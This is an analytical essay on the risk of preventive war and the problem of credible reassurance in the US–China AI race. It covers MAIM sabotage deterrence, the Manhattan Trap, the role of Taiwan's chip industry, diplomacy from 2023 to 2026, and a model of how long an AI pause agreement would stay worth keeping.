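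Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A Chinese analyst who relied on that report would have underestimated Anthropic's progress, while one who assumed the redactions hid a much larger acceleration might have overestimated it.

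## Would a rival attack rather than fall too far behind?

A state that expects to fall far behind may launch a preventive attack, fighting while it still has a chance rather than facing a stronger opponent later. In a contest over AI, it could target data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers, using anything from quiet sabotage to missiles. An open war between the United States and China over AI seems unlikely as long as both think it could turn nuclear. Sabotage is more plausible, and the rivalry could also make a war over Taiwan more likely.

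### Why a promise may not be enough

War is wasteful, so two governments that agreed on how one would end could in theory settle on similar terms without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. A state that is gaining strength may offer generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones later, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work for the point that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides are fully informed.

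Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader and its rival dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years. A war now would decide who gets it for the whole period. Each side would lose 10 by fighting and would have a 50 percent chance of winning. After a year, however, the leader's new technology will cut the rival's chance to 20 percent.

1. Fighting now is worth 40 to the rival: half of 100, minus 10.
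2. If the rival waits, the leader can offer it at most 10 in the first year, which is everything in dispute that year.
3. Nine years remain, worth 90. A war at that point would be worth 8 to the rival (20 percent of 90, minus 10), so the leader has no reason to give it more than 8.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 18, and the rival fights.

Sharing equally for ten years would give each side 50 instead of 40. But the rival knows the leader could abandon this arrangement after a year.

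The shift in power has to be fast as well as large for the rival to attack. Here the rival fights if its chance of winning will drop below about 44 percent within the year. If the decline were slower, the leader could make up for each year's loss with concessions.

The rival must also be fairly sure that the shift is coming, and the more damage a war would do, the surer it has to be. In the table, the rival keeps its 50 percent chance of winning if the shift does not happen.

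| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if the shift is certain | When the rival fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 18 | If the shift is more than 19% likely |
| 35 | 15 | 10 | If the shift is more than 50% likely |
| 45 | 5 | 10 | Never |

A full-scale nuclear war would be far worse than the war in the last row. A nuclear power would therefore preventively attack another only if it expected to keep the fighting limited or thought that falling behind would be about as bad as a nuclear war.

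Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI could make the leader's promises even harder to believe. A fine or a loss of reputation that seems serious today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich and powerful. The leader's aims could also change, either because new people took office or because the same people found they could get away with more.

### Could AI change the balance that much?

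Those who expect a shift on this scale think AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their argument that sufficiently advanced AI would produce new weapons, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation and machines that flood a battlefield with false information. They think that beyond a certain point, the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely or even increase it.

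Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that speed matters more than any single weapon, because a country with vastly better AI could develop and deploy new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. They think a country would most likely gain this advantage through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

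This would be the fast, large shift that the theory requires, but a rival might not be certain enough of it to fight. Patell and Guest point out that the rival would have to believe that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese planners thought each of these was 50 percent likely and independent, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent, too low for war even in the first row of the table. At 60 percent each, it would be about 22 percent, which is enough in that row. Small changes in belief can therefore matter a great deal, at least when the rival expects to lose little from war.

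*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American progress closely, because American projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. But it adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. They might therefore not find American progress threatening.

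### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the case for racing to argue against racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and which some Americans want to imitate for AI. Katzke and Futerman take their first two premises from supporters of a race, without claiming that either is true.

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
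2. States understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. A rival will therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.
4. A state facing such a threat may accept a serious risk of war to remove it.

If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a project to build it could provoke a rival to attack. The rival would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards it would be too late.

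Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running this risk, and reject them all. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no dangerous competitor to beat. The United States might try to hide its progress, but energy use, supply chains and staff movements would reveal a project that size. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. The American lead also will not last if China can steal the research behind it, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

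The first of these three replies is too hasty, because Aschenbrenner expects China to recognize the importance of superintelligence later, which gives a government that shares his view a reason to get ahead before then. The fourth premise is also open to doubt, because attacking a nuclear power threatens a state's survival too. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones. They cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. But the players did not risk losing real cities, as governments would, so they may have been more willing to fight.

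The trap also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that a country can seek a general technological advantage without entering such a race. In principle, this describes the goal Sullivan announced in 2022, which was about chips. But Beijing may find it hard to tell that goal from a bid for superintelligence, since building superintelligence would take the same chips.

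### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that rivals will want to stop any bid for dominance, and they try to make use of this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

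Under MAIM, each country would watch the other's AI projects and make clear which kinds of work it would not tolerate. The main example is fully automated AI research. If a country began such work, its rival would start with covert sabotage and could go on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Since each side would expect this, neither would begin. To keep the threat believable, both would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that the other could no longer disrupt them.

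Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never finds out who sabotaged the project. They think rivals will be tempted to attack superintelligence projects whether or not anyone adopts their plan, and that agreed warnings and limits would make this temptation less dangerous. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push countries towards accepting inspections.

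### Is a decisive advantage within reach?

MAIM and the Manhattan Trap both assume that a large enough lead in AI could be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a country could easily get that far ahead. They suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels. Supporters of a race tend to imagine a single level at which a country gains power over everyone below it. But progress may be more continuous, in which case a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

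The leader would then have to gain a wide lead and keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think theft makes that difficult, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Military strength may also depend less on clever software than on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly to produce them quickly.

Today's gap of a few months in public models is consistent with this view. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did the research by itself. A few months might then separate level 30 from level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility and call it an open question.

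They also list sabotage and missile strikes among the things that could stop a leader from pulling away, which makes their argument less reassuring about war than it first seems. If a lead fails to become decisive only because a rival bombs the data centres, the danger of war remains.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

In an essay on AI for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons, which he considers unlikely to work, or a nearly perfect defence against them.

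A perfect defence seems even less likely to him, because a nuclear weapon does not have to arrive by missile. A state that feared American defences could smuggle small bombs into the country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could keep some in Qinghai Lake, where no American vessel could hunt them.

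Fearon compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between two nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side when its rival has far better AI, China would not need to attack American data centres to survive, and the United States would have less reason to panic about a Chinese lead.

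Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon is too ready to set superintelligence aside because nobody can define it, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, we can't discuss policy sensibly, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere. He concedes that an AI able to control minds on a large scale would defeat his argument.

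Fearon makes a strong case about conquest, but he says less about how a government could protect itself from subversion, which he expects AI to make easier. China's leaders already worry about what chatbots tell their citizens, and nuclear weapons offer little protection against that.

He also accepts that better AI could weaken countries' current nuclear forces, and that the steps they took to restore them could themselves be dangerous. Even an exaggerated fear of a first strike could make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, thinks what leaders believe about AI will matter more than what it can actually do.

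### Who would attack, and when?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash have examined the question most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they developed a set of factors that raise or lower the risk of preventive war and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

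This suggests that the leader may be more dangerous than the laggard. A state that had such AI would know how useful it was and might expect to win, while a state without it would be guessing about a future threat and attacking a stronger opponent. American talk of preventive war against the Soviet Union around 1950, when the United States was still ahead, fits this finding. The American analyst Jacob Stokes has recently written that if China unexpectedly came close to artificial general intelligence first, Washington should consider striking China's data centres, possibly before China succeeded.

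Rendall and his co-authors also see reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as training a computer program. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might take a similar risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

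Experts who tell governments how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but governments that believe the warning have more reason to attack. The newsletter Import AI noted this dilemma in its discussion of the RAND study.

China also has an alternative to war. Mueller suggests that it might let the United States reach advanced AI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to make better use of them. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive. A leading country makes this option less attractive when it extends its lead and tightens security at its laboratories.

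### Would sabotage work?

The main criticism of MAIM is that AI projects give a rival no clear moment to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AI systems doing research without people would be a visible step, and that a threat can work even if its terms are somewhat vague. For example, the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet nobody has shut down its power grid.

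That example also counts against them, because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American threat as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American data centres. If a vague nuclear threat deters attacks on the power grid, it could deter attacks on an AI project too.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a second line of criticism. He thinks sabotage would only delay a determined country. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, but Abecassis had not seen this stop either side. He also finds the plan circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed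 to use that threat to obtain the inspections.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses what it would have lost to sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival could reserve its threats for the riskiest methods, which would encourage safer ones. A country that carried on regardless would also have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by continuing.

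Whether a delay is enough depends on the size of the lead. A six-month setback to the Americans would bring China level if it were six months behind, but if it were 24 months behind it would need four such setbacks, and the United States would presumably improve its defences after the first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. A larger lead may therefore make sabotage less useful and a major attack relatively more attractive.

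Experts also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. MAIM requires countries to leave them somewhat exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, whoever wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience and mutual restraint over threats of attack. Exposed data centres give a frightened rival a less drastic option than starting a war, but they also make an attack easier. Protecting them therefore makes more sense if the main danger is a rival tempted by an easy target than if it is a rival that feels it has run out of options.

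Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That makes such strikes less unthinkable, but it is weak evidence of what China would do in peacetime, because Iran was already at war with the United States and has no nuclear weapons.

### Does Taiwan's chip industry restrain China or tempt it?

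Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. China's claim to the island is much older than its interest in AI, so chips are more likely to affect when and how China acts than whether it wants Taiwan.

China would probably gain little by capturing the factories. They need foreign machines, spare parts, software and skilled engineers, which the United States and its allies could cut off. Stopping production by blockade or bombardment would be easier. It would badly hurt American AI companies and slow the growth of the American lead without an attack on American soil. A blockade can also start small and end quickly, which makes it easier to use as a threat.

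If China is restrained from attacking Taiwan because it would lose AI chips too, export controls weaken that restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwan makes 100 units of AI chips a year for American companies and 20 for Chinese ones, while China makes 10 of its own. A war that stopped Taiwanese production would cut China's supply from 30 to 10. If export controls had already blocked the 20 units, China would lose no AI chips in a war, while American companies would still lose 100. Controls also leave China further behind in peacetime, with a tenth of the American supply instead of nearly a third, so it has more to gain by stopping production for everyone.

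On this reasoning, controls give China less to lose from a war and more reason to start one. The effect is probably small compared with China's other likely losses, including much of its foreign trade and the less advanced Taiwanese chips in its phones and cars, and with the risk of a nuclear exchange. Looser controls would give China somewhat more to lose, but only if it bought the chips. In late 2026 Beijing was keeping H200s out while Washington was restricting the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, so both governments were reducing what China would lose in a war.

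The United States can reduce China's temptation to blockade Taiwan by making more advanced chips at home, because a blockade would then do less damage to American AI. But China might also conclude that the United States had less reason to defend the island.

Fearon's reassurance about nuclear weapons is weaker for Taiwan, which has none of its own. China may also care more about the island than the United States does, which would give it an advantage in a contest over who will accept more risk. AI could change the outcome of a war over Taiwan just by making an invasion noticeably easier or harder, without overturning nuclear deterrence.

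Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender, because better sensors and targeting most endanger troops who have to move in the open, and an invasion fleet would be very exposed. That should discourage an attack once the new weapons are in place. But Chinese leaders could also conclude that their chances of taking Taiwan will only get worse, and preventive-war theory predicts an early attack when leaders believe this. The period before American and Taiwanese forces have these weapons may therefore be more dangerous than the period after.

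## Can a state keep its lead and still reassure its rival?

A state reassures a rival by convincing it, through words or acts, that the state will not use its power against the rival's basic security. A leader can do this and stay ahead, but only by accepting limits that a state seeking dominance would refuse. The United States and China have talked about AI since 2023, but what they have agreed to so far has required little sacrifice from either.

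### What makes a promise believable?

A hostile government can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd did much to develop the theory of costly reassurance, which holds that a state can instead show its intentions through acts that a state wanting only safety would take and a state with hostile aims would not. In the invented example below, the leading state gains 5 if its rival trusts it, because a trusting rival arms less.

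| Offer | Cost to a leader that wants safety | Cost to a leader that wants dominance | Who makes the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A promise** | 0 | 0 | Both, so the rival learns nothing |
| **A moderate limit** | 2 | 8 | Only the leader that wants safety |
| **A drastic limit** | 7 | 12 | Neither |

The moderate limit reassures the rival only if the rival can check that the leader is keeping to it and the leader cannot easily drop it. A leader that could break the limit in secret, or abandon it after a year, might lose only 3 by accepting it, and would then accept the limit whatever its aims were.

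In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to force river crossings. The cuts left Soviet nuclear forces intact but made it much harder to launch the surprise attack on Western Europe that NATO feared. The Soviet Union also needed the savings, so a sceptic could attribute the cuts to economic need.

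### Five assurances and their costs

A leading state can try to reassure its rival by naming a level at which its lead is enough. It gives up nothing by announcing the level, only by reaching it and leaving further advantage unused. Compute suits this best because outsiders can roughly count chips, much as Germany could count British battleships. The rival also has to be able to accept the level. Representative Moolenaar's proposal to hold China below 10 percent of American computing power was definite, but it would have fixed a tenfold American lead. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy finds that in military planning, too, officials kept adding forces in the Indo-Pacific in response to Chinese growth without deciding how much would be enough.

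Narrowing export controls to military uses would be a large concession for a government that wanted to hold back China's whole economy, and a smaller one for a government worried only about China's armed forces. The second government would still take a significant risk, because a civilian buyer can pass chips to a military one. China could reduce that risk by letting outsiders check how buyers use their chips, but it has shown little sign of wanting to, and American proposals for tracking devices made it more suspicious.

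A leading state could promise not to threaten its rival's second-strike capability. In principle, this promise best distinguishes a state that wants safety from one that wants to dictate terms, because the first could keep its own nuclear deterrent and lose little, while the second would give up its most powerful tool. A believable promise would limit things the rival can count, such as missile interceptors, but Trump has ordered a larger missile defence system. Software is harder to limit, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a navy has trained a model to find submarines. China has also made such a promise harder to negotiate. It suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Carnegie.

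Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), argue that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing its own best models or slowing down. Both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through software they share, so both have a good reason to cooperate. But cooperation reveals little about a leader's intentions, because a leader bent on dominance would also want to prevent such accidents. A leader that reported its own failures would reveal more because, as Zhang and Du point out, whoever discloses a failure bears the consequences and may show attackers where to strike.

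Verified limits on compute would require a leader to stop building what it would need for dominance, and inspectors could check whether it had stopped. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its compute, admit inspectors to count chips, and train models only in audited data centres. This would be the most convincing option, but also the one most likely to require sacrifices that even a peaceful leader would refuse.

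### Explaining intentions, 2023–2024

The Biden administration mostly tried to reassure China by explaining itself. Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi talked for more than 15 hours in Vienna in May 2023, and met again in Malta, Washington, Bangkok and Beijing by August 2024. Sarah Beran, who worked on China at the National Security Council, told Carnegie that the aim was predictability, "something to stand in for trust".

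Sullivan told Wang that American controls were a response to China's behaviour around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, not a campaign against its development. He also tried to persuade Wang that two countries could compete without one having to lose. In Vienna, Wang rejected "competition" as a description of the relationship. The Americans learned that Chinese leaders took the word to mean that one side wins and the other loses. Beijing kept to its own formula in public, but Carnegie judges from Beijing's calmer diplomacy in Biden's last two years that it almost certainly accepted the American description while he was president.

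The channel seems to have helped most over Taiwan, where Sullivan could describe what Washington was doing to restrain the island's government. Many former officials credit these talks for China's mild reaction when Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, won Taiwan's presidency in January 2024, though the opposition's gains in the legislature also helped. Sullivan had less restraint to describe on technology. Carnegie describes Beijing's response to new restrictions in 2023 and 2024 as comparatively subdued, but China's first mineral controls came less than two months after the Vienna meeting. Chinese officials also concluded that they needed "technological deterrence", meaning threats of their own that could stop further controls.

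Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to start talks on the risks of advanced AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. The clearest bargain at Woodside concerned fentanyl, not AI. The United States lifted sanctions on a Chinese police forensics institute, and China acted against suppliers of the chemicals used to make the drug. American intelligence analysts had judged the sanctions purely symbolic, but the exchange worked because Chinese negotiators needed something to show their superiors. This suggests that a state can get a specific favour by conceding something minor, even if the concession proves nothing about its intentions.

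In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had agreed to shared language on AI and nuclear arms. But the statement ruled out something neither government appeared to want, and it included no way to verify compliance. Seventeen days later, after another round of American chip rules, China tightened its mineral export controls.

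### The incident channel and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who recommended the talks partly because they would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. That is a sensible reason for Washington to attend, but it is unlikely to reassure Beijing. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

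During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had said both leaders agreed to use the American term. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

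The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week after his speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

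The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and he called this a major achievement of the trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but does not describe this as an agreement. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

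Bessent's wording also varied. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

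The two governments also seem to disagree about whether AI talks are separate from the rest of the relationship. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the AI dialogue "integral" to strategic stability. If Beijing treats the dialogue as part of the wider relationship, it may suspend the AI talks over Taiwan, as it did the nuclear talks.

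### Did chip sales reassure Beijing?

The renewed sales of American chips to China since 2025 do not credibly reassure Beijing, because a government seeking dominance would also have had good reason to offer them. The sales earned Nvidia billions of dollars, Washington could stop them at any time, and officials had said they wanted China to depend on American technology.

Beijing could also see the resumption of H20 sales in July 2025 as a concession, because it came weeks after China had used its control of rare earths to get other American restrictions lifted. If Chinese officials thought pressure had produced the sales, they would have seen them mainly as evidence of their own leverage rather than of American intentions.

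China's behaviour fits the idea of a trap better, since it questioned the H20's security and then held up H200s in Hong Kong. Bessent blamed the "paucity of orders" on China's efforts to build its own chips. Either way, there is no sign that the sales slowed China's drive for self-reliance, which a reassured government could have relaxed. It also didn't help that the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to the détente.

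### How long would a leader have to respond to cheating?

A leader that agrees to stop needs time to react if its rival secretly carries on. The economist Li Gan models how much time a lead provides in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and the follower is six months behind. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

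That would take the follower 12 months, not six. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and this source dries up as it draws level. In a simpler version of the model, with the follower's own research at a constant speed, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's borrowed progress divided by its own. If it borrows four times as much as it discovers, the multiplier is about 2. If it borrows and discovers equally, the multiplier is about 1.4. A lead over a rival that mostly copies is therefore safer to pause on than the same lead over one that does its own research.

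Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and in the model compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

Gan then asks how long an agreement would remain worth keeping. With illustrative values, each country gets 2.5 from the agreement, before the cost of monitoring, and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond.

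1. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the race, with 1 instead of 3.2.
2. Cheating stops paying if the chance of this is at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
3. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance that high, and both countries pay for it.
4. Once the agreement is worth less than 1 after this cost, they prefer to race.

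| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. That date is not a forecast, and it moves a long way when the assumptions change.

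- **The cost of monitoring** matters most. If it halves, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If it doubles, the countries never sign.
- **The growth of compute** sets the speed of the clock. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A cap on new chips would slow the clock, and in this model a complete halt to growth would stop it.
- **The follower's strength** also matters. One with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring.
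- **The definition of losing** is open to question. The model treats any overtaking as decisive. Yet with the same numbers, a leader that waited through the full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- **The danger of a race** affects whether threats are believable. The example gives a race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments thought it was 80 percent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower would have no reason to fear being caught. The agreement would then hold only from about month six to month ten.

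Shared safety research helps in this model, though it proves little about intentions. If both countries verifiably do as much safety research as the leader, the agreement is worth more and lasts until month 25.5. Plan A's five-year pause would still need much cheaper monitoring than Gan's example assumes, slower growth in compute, or both.

The result looks more hopeful than it should for two reasons. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn, which are a large part of what the United States and China would be reluctant to give up. The 32 percent chance of detection also deters only a government that weighs risks and gains as the model assumes. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

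A larger lead has mixed effects on the agreement. If methods spread to the follower half as fast, the leader would have nearly 15 months to respond instead of 12. But if the leader could expect to win 60 percent of the control at stake in a race, instead of 50 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The agreement would then last less than three months.

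### Restraint now or later?

Opponents of concessions argue that China would take them and give nothing in return. China built up its own chip industry under both loose and strict American controls, and it has broken off arms talks over an unrelated dispute. Gan's model also supports caution, because a rival with more compute catches up faster, so selling it chips leaves less time to respond to cheating. Bessent calls the lead itself the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

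The opposing argument is that a leader can most safely show restraint while it is ahead. If its rival cheats, the leader still has months to respond. If it waits until the two are nearly equal, a secret advance could put the rival in front at once, and both would need far more inspection before either dared to stop. Past rivalries offer this view only limited support, since the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles when they were roughly equal. But missiles do not improve themselves, as AI might, and a country that cheated on a missile treaty by a few dozen could not have disarmed the other.

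The two arguments are partly about different concessions. The case against concessions is strong for advanced chips, which remain useful to China even if it breaks every promise it made to get them. The case is much weaker for limits on the leader's own conduct, such as a ceiling on its interceptors or compute, because the leader can lift them if China does not respond. But limits that are easy to lift are also less convincing. The leader can address this by starting with limits small enough that it could withstand a betrayal, asking for a visible concession in return, and going further only if China makes one.

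The United States could narrow its controls with less risk if China reciprocated by declaring its largest data centres and letting inspectors confirm that its armed forces were not using them. Neither government has offered anything of that kind. The incident channel could provide a smaller test of intentions, because a hostile state would rather hide a serious failure in its own AI than report it before the other side found out.
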